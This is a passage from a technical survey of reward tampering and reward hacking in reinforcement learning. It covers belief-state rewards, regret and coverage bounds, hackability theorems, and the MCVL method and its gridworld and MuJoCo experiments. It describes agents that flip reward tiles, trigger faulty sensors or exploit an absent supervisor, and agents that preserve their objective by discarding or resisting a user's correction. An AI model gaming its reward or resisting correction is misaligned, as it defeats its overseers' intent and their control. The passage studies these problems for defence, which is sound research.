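Hibbard's solution to input tampering was to compute utility from the agent's model of the environment. In the 2021 paper, the reward function takes the agent's belief state, a summary of past actions and observations that the agent uses to predict its next observation. The belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. In the grid, a fifth fake picture removes all the others and restores the agent's view. To predict what it will then see, the agent has to track where the real diamonds are, even while pictures cover its camera.

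This solves the problem only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it is wrong about some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them. The belief state must also contain the relevant information. If no future observation could reveal where the diamonds are, an agent trained to predict observations would not need to represent their positions.

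The meaning of the belief state must also stay the same. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 and 10% in state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the second.

People giving feedback cannot compare two belief states directly, because each is a long list of numbers inside a network. They would need to judge an image or a description decoded from each one. If the decoder produces the image the agent expects from its camera, people will see the fake diamonds, and the original problem returns. The decoder would have to show what the agent believes is behind the pictures.

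*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The researchers trained a small probe to estimate from a model's internal features whether its statements were hallucinated, and used its output as a reward. Hallucinations fell by 58%, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using a capable language model as the judge. The method requires well-calibrated features, meaning that the confidence they indicate matches how often the statements are true, and the researchers found that this held for hallucinations. During training, they took the features from the original model, not the one they were changing. The probe later selected responses about equally well with features from either model, which suggests that training had not changed the features in a way that affected the probe.

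## Do the formal guarantees survive when the answers are only approximately right?

Trained reward models make mistakes, so an agent that queries one will plan with some wrong scores. The argument that a current-reward agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function doesn't require that function to be accurate, but any argument that the agent will do the intended task requires accuracy.

### No incentive to tamper, even with the wrong function

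Everitt and Hutter derive their claims about tampering from the arrows in their diagrams, without using the reward function's numerical outputs. Under the same assumptions, the claims therefore also hold for a reward function with every sign reversed. They also hold however capable the agent becomes.

Suppose the grid with one diamond and two rocks starts with reversed values, and the agent cannot reach the user tile. A TI-unaware agent will push both rocks into the goal area and leave the diamond outside. It scores this outcome at 2 per step, and flipping a tile would not raise that score. The intended reward for this outcome is −2 per step, and the best policy would earn 1, so the regret is 3 per step. The agent has no incentive to tamper, but it does the opposite of the task, and a more capable agent would do the same thing faster.

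Everitt and Hutter describe their work as complementary to reward modelling. They study how to keep an agent from tampering with a well-designed reward-learning process, which is a separate question from whether that process produces accurate scores.

### When every score is nearly right

The simplest performance guarantee assumes that the learned reward R̂(s) differs from the intended reward R(s) by at most ε in every state s. The total score of a plan that covers m states is then off by at most mε. In the worst case, the best plan's score is mε too low and a worse plan's score is mε too high, so the agent can lose up to 2mε of intended reward by choosing the worse plan.

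To derive this, let J(π) be the expected intended return of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected return according to the model. Let π* be the policy with the highest J and π̂ the policy with the highest Ĵ. The regret is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are each at most mε. The middle bracket is at most 0, because no policy has a higher Ĵ than π̂. So the regret is at most 2mε. With 100 steps and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the regret is at most 2.

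An agent can lose this much. If one plan is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, the model might score both at 0.99. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the worse plan, it loses 0.02 per step, or 2 over 100 steps.

In the grid with one diamond and three rocks, the intended reward for pushing in only the diamond is 3 higher than for pushing in everything. If the error in each state's score is below 1.5, half that gap, pushing in only the diamond still scores higher. Plans whose intended rewards are closer together require more accurate scores.

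Human comparisons leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined, so a model might add 100 to every state's reward. Even if the model were otherwise perfect, ε would then be at least 100, but the ranking of plans of equal length would not change. A designer can therefore subtract a constant before measuring the error. The constant matters if plans differ in length, because an agent that receives an extra 100 per step will prefer to keep the episode going.

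The model's own scores can sometimes give a tighter bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) derives the exact worst-case regret for a single prompt with a finite list of responses. If every score is within ε of the intended reward and the system always returns the top-scoring response, the worst-case regret is 2ε minus the top response's lead over the runner-up, or zero if the lead is larger than 2ε. With scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and errors of at most 0.15, the regret is at most 0.1. If the errors are at most 0.1, the top response must be at least as good as the other. When two responses tie, choosing between them at random reduces the worst-case expected regret from 2ε to ε.

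*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) obtains the same factor of two for an agent that uses a learned evaluator to choose which experiences to learn from.

All of these bounds need an error limit that holds everywhere, and trained models rarely have one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find that in many realistic cases, the learned or hand-written reward differs from the intended one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

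The derivation also assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest learned return. An agent that scores a short list of plans can do this, but a policy trained by gradual updates may get stuck before finding it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes one such case. Suppose the starting policy's responses average 0.3 under the reward model, the best response scores 0.9, and a bad response scores 0.5 when it deserves much less. The bad response doesn't score highly enough to be chosen in the end, but training can stall near it, which slows the improvement in intended reward.

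### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on average, over data similar to its training data. Suppose one state makes up a millionth of that data and the model overrates its reward by 1,000. This adds only 0.001 to the average error. But an agent that maximizes the model's score may go to that state and stay there, where the model overrates its reward by 1,000 at every step. If intended rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the intended reward in this state is 0, the agent can miss all the intended reward it could have received.

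A smaller error would be enough. Overrating the state by 1.1 on the same scale would make it look better than any correctly scored state, and would add about a millionth to the average error. A test set of 100,000 states drawn from the same data would have only about a 10% chance of containing the state.

The missing information is how much more often the agent visits a state than the training data did. Let D(s) be the probability of state s in the training data, and d(s) the share of the agent's time that it spends there. If d(s) is at most C × D(s) for every state, then

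average error where the agent goes ≤ C × average error on the training data,

where errors count as positive in either direction. The number C measures coverage, and a smaller C means better coverage. If the agent visits states exactly as often as they occur in the data, C is 1 and the measured average applies directly. An agent that stays in the one-in-a-million state has a C of a million, which turns the average error of 0.001 back into 1,000. If the agent visits a state that never occurs in the data, no finite C exists and the training error gives no guarantee.

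Bounding regret requires data that cover both the policy the agent chooses and the best policy. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the model might underrate it. If C is large enough for both policies and ē is the average training error, the regret over m steps is at most 2mCē.

If every state has a positive probability in the training data, a low enough average error limits the error in every state and so guarantees low regret. How low it must be depends on the probability of the rarest state. If that probability is one in a million, an average error of 0.00000001 ensures that the error in every state is at most 0.01, so the regret over 100 steps is at most 2. No fixed average error above zero is safe for all training distributions, because the overrated state could always be rarer.

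Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version of the coverage bound for language models. It uses the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight:

error in a policy's average reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square training error.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the prompts and responses that occur in use and those in the reward model's training data. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average of the ratio d/D over the prompts and responses that occur in use. If a policy concentrates evenly on a tenth of the training distribution, this ratio is 10 for every prompt and response in use, so the multiplier is √10, or about 3.2. A training error of 0.05 could then become 0.16.

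The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy never produces anything with zero probability in the training data, and that χ² is finite. The training error in the formula is measured against the intended reward, which developers typically can't observe from people's comparisons. A reward model's accuracy at predicting which response people chose doesn't measure this error. Sampling more responses from the policy gives a more precise estimate of its learned reward but doesn't reduce the training error.

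Tang and colleagues also separate a shift in prompts from a shift in responses. Each shift has its own multiplier, and the total is at most their product, so a factor of 2 for new prompts and 3 for new responses gives at most 6.

Best-of-n selection has good coverage by this measure if the reward model was trained on responses from the same policy to similar prompts. Selecting among n samples makes any response at most n times as likely, so with n = 64, C is at most 64 and the root-mean-square multiplier is at most 8. A planner that considers arbitrary futures has no such limit, because its plans may lead to states that no earlier policy produced.

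Designers can also improve coverage by choosing where to collect human judgments. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The bound combines the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled data with a coverage factor. Because it uses the variance, a constant error does not increase the bound. The variance shrinks as labels accumulate, but the coverage factor can be unbounded, so the method focuses on choosing which responses to label. The labels need to cover a range of policies between the one the learned reward would produce and the one the intended reward would produce.

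### When can a learned reward never mislead?

These bounds limit the damage from errors. A stricter requirement is that improving the learned return must never reduce the intended return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

One of their examples is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic, it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner, so the learned reward and the owner's reward are hackable. If the learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the two are unhackable. It gives the same score to some sets of rooms that the owner values differently, but it never gives the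 worse of two sets a higher score.

This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.4 and always cleans the kitchen. The learned reward that counts the attic and the bedroom ranks the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0.4, even though the second is better under the intended reward, at 1.4 to 0.5.

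Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current state and action. They also assume that the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small change to that policy's action probabilities. If neither reward function gives all available policies the same return, the pair is unhackable only if both functions rank those policies identically.

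The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each state and action is multiplied by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, so policies with equal return lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for the two reward functions are not parallel, some small change of policy increases the return under one function and decreases it under the other.

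Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has a counterpart that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. A planner with a fixed list of plans has a finite set of policies, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. But the theorem proves only that a suitable reward function exists, and a network trained on human comparisons might not be one.

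Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a single pair of policies can make a reward function hackable, even if training would never encounter them or their returns barely differ. A model that is within ε of the intended reward in every state may still be hackable, but any two policies it misranks differ by at most 2mε in intended return.

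A current-reward agent also relies on predicted states, which have a similar problem. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, if a set of policies contains an open set, an imperfect model of the environment will reverse the order of some pair of policies, even with a perfect reward function. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly or give them all the same return.

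The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes costly. Let δ be the largest difference between the predicted and actual probability of any set of next states, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two models cannot disagree about any pair of policies by more than ε each way as long as

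effective horizon < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.001, the largest reversal this condition allows is about 0.1 for a horizon of 10 and about 10 for a horizon of 100. Making the horizon ten times as long increases the possible effect of prediction errors a hundredfold, but that of reward errors only tenfold. The condition is conservative, so the actual reversals may be much smaller.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

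Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition that depends on a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning or a simulation of ordinary human driving. The learned reward must correlate positively with the intended reward, with correlation r, over the states and actions the base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less intended reward than the base policy.

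In their traffic example, the intended reward is a short total commute and the stand-in is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a few autonomous cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind them never get on.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

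intended gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how much the states and actions the new policy visits differ from those the base policy visits. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 2 standard deviations of learned reward. If χ² is 1, the intended gain is at least (2 − 0.6)/0.8 = 1.75. If χ² is 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, which allows for the new policy being worse than the base policy.

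As with the coverage bounds, the new policy must never do anything that has zero probability under the base policy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive limit exists, so a designer has to look for one, for example by training with a penalty on χ².

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions, not the states they lead to. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single response, but when an agent acts over many steps, a slight change in its actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement for such an agent.

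They tested this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the stand-in reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. Under the intended reward, the base policy had a return of about −73,000, and training on the stand-in without a penalty reduced it to −599,000. A χ² penalty on action probabilities gave about −75,000, slightly worse than the base policy, while a χ² penalty on the states and actions visited gave about −48,000. Each penalized result uses the penalty strength that worked best for that method, which would be harder to identify without access to the intended reward.

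Other researchers have built on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward function is not hackable under this definition, though it might still be under Skalse and colleagues' stricter one. Many different reward functions can have the same correlation with the intended one, so *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of sufficiently correlated functions instead of a single one.

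These results suggest limiting which plans a planning agent may consider. If a plan leads far from anything the base policy does, a high score is little evidence that the plan is good.

### How wrong scores can bring tampering back

The incentive claim still requires state-based rewards, which ignore the future values on the tiles. A designer who writes the reward as a formula can leave those values out. But a network that scores pictures of the whole grid receives the value tiles as input, and it may learn to use them if, for example, the clips that people preferred happened to show the rock tile at +1.

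The earlier grid has one diamond and three rocks, and its tiles start at the intended values. Suppose the learned function counts the objects correctly at those values but wrongly adds 5 whenever the rock tile in a predicted picture shows +1. Once the objects are in place, four plans score as follows at each step.

| Plan | Intended reward | Today's learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Push in the diamond only | 1 | 1 |
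| Push in all four objects | −2 | −2 |
| Flip the rock value, then push in the diamond only | 1 | 6 |
| Flip the rock value, then push in all four | −2 | 3 |

A TI-unaware agent chooses the third plan, expecting 6 per step. After the flip, the new function values rocks at +1, so the agent changes its plan and pushes rocks in too. The new function scores the result at 4 + 5 = 9, while the intended reward is −2. A TI-aware agent foresees this change of plan, but the pre-flip function still gives that future 3 per step, compared with 1 for leaving the tile alone, so this agent flips the tile as well.

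The claim is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because one of its assumptions no longer holds. In the diagram, the learned function adds a path from the agent's action, through the future tile value, to today's score.

A much smaller error can be enough to send the TI-unaware agent to the tile. Suppose the spurious bonus is 0.05 per step, 100 steps remain, and the detour to the tile delays the diamond by four steps. The agent loses 4 from the delay but expects to gain almost 5 from the bonus, so it takes the detour. With ε = 0.05, the bound for every state would limit its regret to 10. But the rocks it pushes in after the flip reduce the reward by 3 per step, which could add up to more than 200. The bound doesn't apply because it requires the agent to keep maximizing the same function, and the flip replaces that function with a much less accurate one. A TI-aware agent would leave the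 tile alone, since it would need a bonus of more than 3 per step to make up for the rocks.

The same kind of error could also discourage tampering. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the tampering's effects are visible in the state. If the learned function subtracted 5 for a flipped rock tile, neither agent would flip it. But if the user later decided they wanted rocks and set the tile to +1 themselves, today's function would subtract 5 for that too, so even a TI-unaware agent would have a reason to stop the user.

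Hiding the tiles from the network restores the assumption, but the agent may still change them, because the function also has to score the agent's position. Suppose the network mistakenly gives 5 points whenever the agent stands on the square that contains the rock tile. The agent will go there for the points, which also flips the value. Today's score doesn't depend on the flipped value, so the agent still has no incentive to change its reward function, as claimed. It changes the function anyway because the learned objective directly rewards an action that tampers with it.

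Low training error gives little protection against either mistake. If people compared only clips of normal behaviour, the training data contains no flipped tiles, so the comparisons do not constrain the network's output for them. Even if flipped tiles appeared in one clip in a million, a spurious reward of 5 would add only 0.000005 to the average error.

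## Has an agent been built that judges its own changes with a learned reward model?

Yes, Opryshko and colleagues built an agent, in small simulated environments, that uses its current reward model to decide which experiences to learn from. They call the method Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL).

MCVL uses the agent's current reward model to compare possible future versions of the agent, whereas a current-reward agent uses its current reward function to compare plans. The MCVL agent forecasts how it would behave after learning from an experience, and discards the experience if its current reward model scores that behaviour lower than its behaviour without that learning.

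The reward model in MCVL learns from the rewards the agent observes, not from human judgments, so the method has to keep tampered rewards out of the model's training data.

### Training two copies

MCVL works with algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Each transition records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. The agent starts with a set of transitions that contain no hacking, and uses them to train its first reward model and value function. It then handles each new transition as follows:

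1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, it keeps the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the buffer alone, and the other also learns from the new transition.
3. It runs both copies' policies from the same starting states and scores them with its current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
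4. It keeps the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If that copy scores lower, the agent discards the transition and the environment resets.

The live agent then makes one ordinary training update from the buffer, which also updates the reward model.

The score for a run of n steps is

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

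Here R̂ is the reward model and Q is the value function, which estimates the return from step n onwards. A policy's overall score, Ĵ, is the average over several runs. In most of the gridworlds, n is 30 and γ is 0.95, so the value function's estimate has a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21.

In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. If the agent flips the switch while exploring and then pushes a rock into the goal area, the reward is much higher than the model predicted, which triggers a check. The copy that learns from this transition starts to gather rocks. The frozen reward model still rates diamonds above rocks, so this copy scores lower and the agent discards the transition.

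The copies need to train long enough to change their behaviour, which took 500 to 10,000 updates depending on the task. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update barely changes the policy, and by the time the policy did change, the reward model and value function had already learned to score the hack highly.

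### What the guarantees require

The theory assumes that the evaluator is ε-accurate, meaning that each copy's score differs from its intended return by at most ε:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε.

Let J⁺ be the intended return of the copy that learned from the new transition, and J⁰ that of the other copy. Opryshko and colleagues prove three properties:

- **Safety:** if J⁺ < J⁰ − 2ε, the agent rejects the transition.
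- **Permissiveness:** if the agent rejects the transition, then J⁺ < J⁰ + 2ε.
- **Bounded degradation:** if the agent accepts the transition, then J⁺ ≥ J⁰ − 2ε.

The third property is logically equivalent to the first. The factor of two appears for the same reason as in the general regret bound.

Suppose ε is 1 and J⁰ is 10, so the copy without the transition scores between 9 and 11. If J⁺ is 7, the other copy scores at most 8, and the agent rejects the transition. If J⁺ is 13, that copy scores at least 12, and the agent accepts. If J⁺ is 9, that copy scores between 8 and 10, and the agent could accept or reject. Accepting would then give a true value of 9 instead of 10.

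These limits apply to a single decision, not to the total loss over a training run in which the agent accepts thousands of transitions. The live agent's policy may also differ from the forecast, because the copy trains on the new transition in every batch, while the live agent samples it only occasionally.

If the agent tests its copies in the true environment and averages over enough runs, the evaluator's error is at most

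(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and value function for any state and action. With the gridworld settings, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If ε_R is 0.01 and ε_Q is 0.5, the total is 0.26, so the agent rejects any transition that would reduce the intended return by more than about 0.53. But if the reward model is wrong by 0.5 in even one state, the threshold rises to about 15.9. Rewards in these tasks lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can have a return above 20, and the guarantee then rules out very little.

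The actual margin is probably smaller than 2ε, because the same networks score both copies from the same starting states. If both copies begin along the same route and the reward model overrates it, both scores rise equally and the comparison does not change. But errors in states that only one copy visits do not cancel, and a hack may well take one copy into such states.

There is no guarantee that ε is small. Training on hack-free data helps the evaluator start out accurate, and successful filtering keeps later data clean, but hack-free data do not show what reward hacked states should receive. If the agent mistakenly accepts a hacking transition, the reward model also trains on it and may then score similar behaviour higher.

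### The seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They modified the robot tasks to include false sources of reward.

| Task | Intended goal | What increases the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Pressing a cell that pays +5, while the box moves down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing the cell when no supervisor is present |
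| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | Stepping into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Gather diamonds, not rocks | Flipping a switch that makes rocks worth +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in a hidden region for 15 steps, which pays +50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot move forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed, which triggers a faulty sensor |
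| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | Running with the front tip very low, which triggers another faulty sensor |

The experiments compared MCVL with three alternatives, using ten random seeds per task. The base learner was the same algorithm without the check. The oracle was trained on the intended reward, which MCVL never observes. The frozen policy stopped learning after the initial hack-free training.

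The base learners hacked the reward, while MCVL's final performance was comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. In the robot tasks, MCVL did much better than the frozen policy, so it had not succeeded merely by preserving what the agent knew at the start. In three of the gridworlds, MCVL performed well sooner than the oracle did. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that rejecting transitions that would cause large changes early on acts as a kind of curriculum.

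In another version of Box Moving, the agent could collect the +5 while still moving the box upwards. MCVL's check accepted all of these transitions despite the unexpected reward, and the agent learned the best policy. With a simpler rule that discarded every transition with an unexpected reward, the agent did not reach the best policy in the main version of the task, because the rule also removed useful information.

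### Is the check necessary?

A simpler design did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training, trained the agent on the model's scores instead of the observed rewards, and removed the check. This design matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In those tasks, a small amount of hack-free data was enough to train a usable reward model.

The simpler design failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds ended below the worst oracle seed. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but MCVL used a world model there and the simpler design did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check. In Ant, average performance was similar to the oracle's, but in one seed the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model. Its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its intended return collapsed.

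With the frozen reward model, every score becomes a training reward, so the policy can train directly on the model's errors. MCVL's policy instead learns from observed rewards, and the reward model only helps decide which transitions the policy learns from.

Another alternative, which Laidlaw and colleagues propose, is to penalize an agent for moving away from a safe policy. In the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues tested this without training agents, by checking whether any penalty strength would rank the oracle's policy above both the frozen policy and a hacking one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked for any seed. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they constructed the policies and measured the distance between them. The oracle's policy is sometimes so different from the safe one that a penalty large enough to prevent hacking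 also prevents the improvement.

### Where the agent got its help

Without hack-free data, MCVL hacked as much as the base learner. In Box Moving, 300 initial training steps on hack-free data were enough for the agent to avoid the hack on every seed. The researchers collected this data for the gridworlds by building safe versions without the switch, bucket or other means of hacking. For the robot tasks, they used random actions, which rarely triggered the false rewards. A designer who does not know the hacks cannot remove them in advance, and random actions may trigger the easy ones.

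The reward model also performed worse on unfamiliar inputs. Showing ten supervisors instead of one in Absent Supervisor was a purely visual change, but it made the predicted rewards far less accurate and the check less consistent. Removing two walls after the initial training also made the check less reliable.

In most experiments, the agent tested its copies in the actual simulator, so errors in a world model could not affect the scores. The agent also worked in Box Moving with a small world model trained on 50 episodes of random exploration. Opryshko and colleagues leave learned models for more complex environments to future work.

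In Tomato Watering, the agent can tamper with the reward function's input by using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided this hack only when the researchers supplied a world model that tracked the real tomatoes as well as the agent's observations. Supplying that model removed the main difficulty of the task.

The agent also relied on resets. MCVL does not change how the agent explores, so the agent can still flip a switch or press a false reward button, but it avoids learning from the result. In early tests, it sometimes missed a second hack in the same episode, so the environment resets after each rejection. In Rocks and Diamonds, the researchers also had to score copies from the start of the episode. Once a rock was in the goal area, neither copy could remove it, so comparisons from that point always came out the same.

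A single check in Ant or HalfCheetah requires 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps. Few transitions triggered a check, so total training time increased by a factor of only 3.0 in Ant and 4.2 in HalfCheetah. Checking fewer transitions saves time, but any hack that raises the reward by less than the threshold goes unchecked.

Even with unlimited computing power, the check would preserve mistakes that the reward model had already learned. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the initial reward model gives high reward for collecting boosts, MCVL will accept transitions that teach this behaviour.

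The check could also reject a legitimate correction. If the user decided they wanted rocks and raised the reward for rocks, the new reward would look much like the effect of the switch. The current reward model would give a low score to a copy that gathered rocks, so the agent would discard the transition. Like a TI-aware agent, MCVL tends to preserve its current objective, but it does this by ignoring the correction rather than by trying to stop the user.

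### Other implementations

An earlier design restricts the agent's actions instead of its training data. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that learns a utility function from its rewards. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. If a chess agent rigs its sensor to report a win, the first prediction will be close to 1 and the second will usually be lower. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Everitt and Hutter prove that it then chooses actions by the expected utility of the resulting states under its current beliefs. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to specify suitable initial beliefs.

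*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes current-reward optimization as fitting a world model and a reward model to recorded data, then training the policy only against those models. The paper's experiments, in a 3D environment called REALab, test decoupled approval instead. The robot-arm system that used GPT-4o to judge generated video is similar in structure to current-reward optimization, but its researchers measured task success, not tampering.

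As of October 2026, no implementation at language-model scale appears to use a model's current learned reward to decide which changes to accept. The closest systems use only parts of the method. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts when reward hacking will become dominant in a language model's training on coding tasks. Its simulator learns from a few smaller training runs and found training curricula that lasted 96.6% longer without hacking. It compares curricula by when hacking is likely to begin, not by the score that a current reward model gives the resulting policy.

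Other methods filter training examples. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a process reward model to select responses with sound reasoning, while *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) checks for signs of hacking in the gradients, which determine how training changes the network. Unlike these methods, which evaluate the example itself, MCVL evaluates the policy that would result from learning from it. This can reveal harm that is not apparent in the example.

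To apply MCVL's check to a language model, developers would have to train and test two copies of it for each suspicious response or batch of responses. A smaller test may be practical. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains small open-weight models with reinforcement learning in a framework based on AI Safety Gridworlds, the collection that includes Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering.

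## How reliable are reward models on hypothetical and never-visited states?

A purely visual change made Opryshko and colleagues' reward model unreliable. An agent that plans with a reward model will query it about many states at least as unfamiliar as the visually changed ones, and the comparisons that trained the model may contain no information about how to score them.

### Many reward functions fit the same comparisons

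Suppose people train a reward model for the gridworld by comparing three states: an empty goal area, a goal area with one diamond, and a goal area with one rock. They prefer the diamond to the empty area and the empty area to the rock. Let d be the number of diamonds in the goal area and r the number of rocks. Two models that fit these comparisons are

model A: d − r

model B: d − r + 4dr

| Goal area | Model A | Model B |
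|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | −1 | −1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 4 |

The models give identical scores to the three training states, so they agree on the probability of every human choice between those states. More comparisons of those states would not distinguish the models, and neither would a test set drawn from the same states. The models differ only when a diamond and a rock are both in the goal area. An agent that plans with model B will push in both and expect a reward of 4. The intended reward for that is 0, while pushing in the diamond alone would have earned 1.

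A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates without singling one out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how large this set remains when the comparisons are unlimited. Their environments have finitely many states, and the reward depends on the transition (the state, action and next state). A judge compares stretches of behaviour and makes mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

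If the judge compares every possible stretch, including single transitions, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, but the rewards of impossible transitions can take any value. If the judge compares only whole runs from the start of an episode, the rewards of unreachable transitions can take any value too. The learned function can also shift reward between reachable transitions, as long as the total for every run changes by the same amount.

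The judge's mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how large the reward gap is. If a judge chooses the better option 73% of the time, the gap is about 1, but if the judge never errs, the choices show only which option is better. An agent also needs to know the size of the gaps when outcomes are uncertain. If it knows only that X beats Y and Y beats Z, it can't tell whether a coin flip between X and Z is better than getting Y for certain.

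Even after unlimited comparisons, more than one reward function fits the data, but the differences are mostly harmless for an agent that acts in the same environment. Real comparisons, however, cover a tiny fraction of the possible states. For the rest, the score depends on which of the fitting functions the training procedure favours. The same is true of states that the agent can reach only after the environment changes. The problem is worse for reward functions learned from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences differ even slightly between the training environment and the new one, the average learned reward for that action can take any value.

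### Features that coincide in training

These gaps matter more because networks don't generalize as people do. A network often relies on a feature that merely accompanies the intended one in the training data, which researchers call causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so "run to the right" fits the data as well as "get the coin".

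Length often plays this role in text. According to *RRM* (2024), if 80% of preferred responses are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people's preferences depend only on content quality. A hidden factor increases both quality and length, and the reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of quality. The fitted model gives length a weight of about 0.53 because length helps predict quality in the data. Adding 10 units of padding then raises the score by 5.3 without improving the content.

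In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. A program generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so they contained no human error. They tested the model on 1,770 new comparisons and then trained a policy on its scores.

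| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on the model | Success of policy trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
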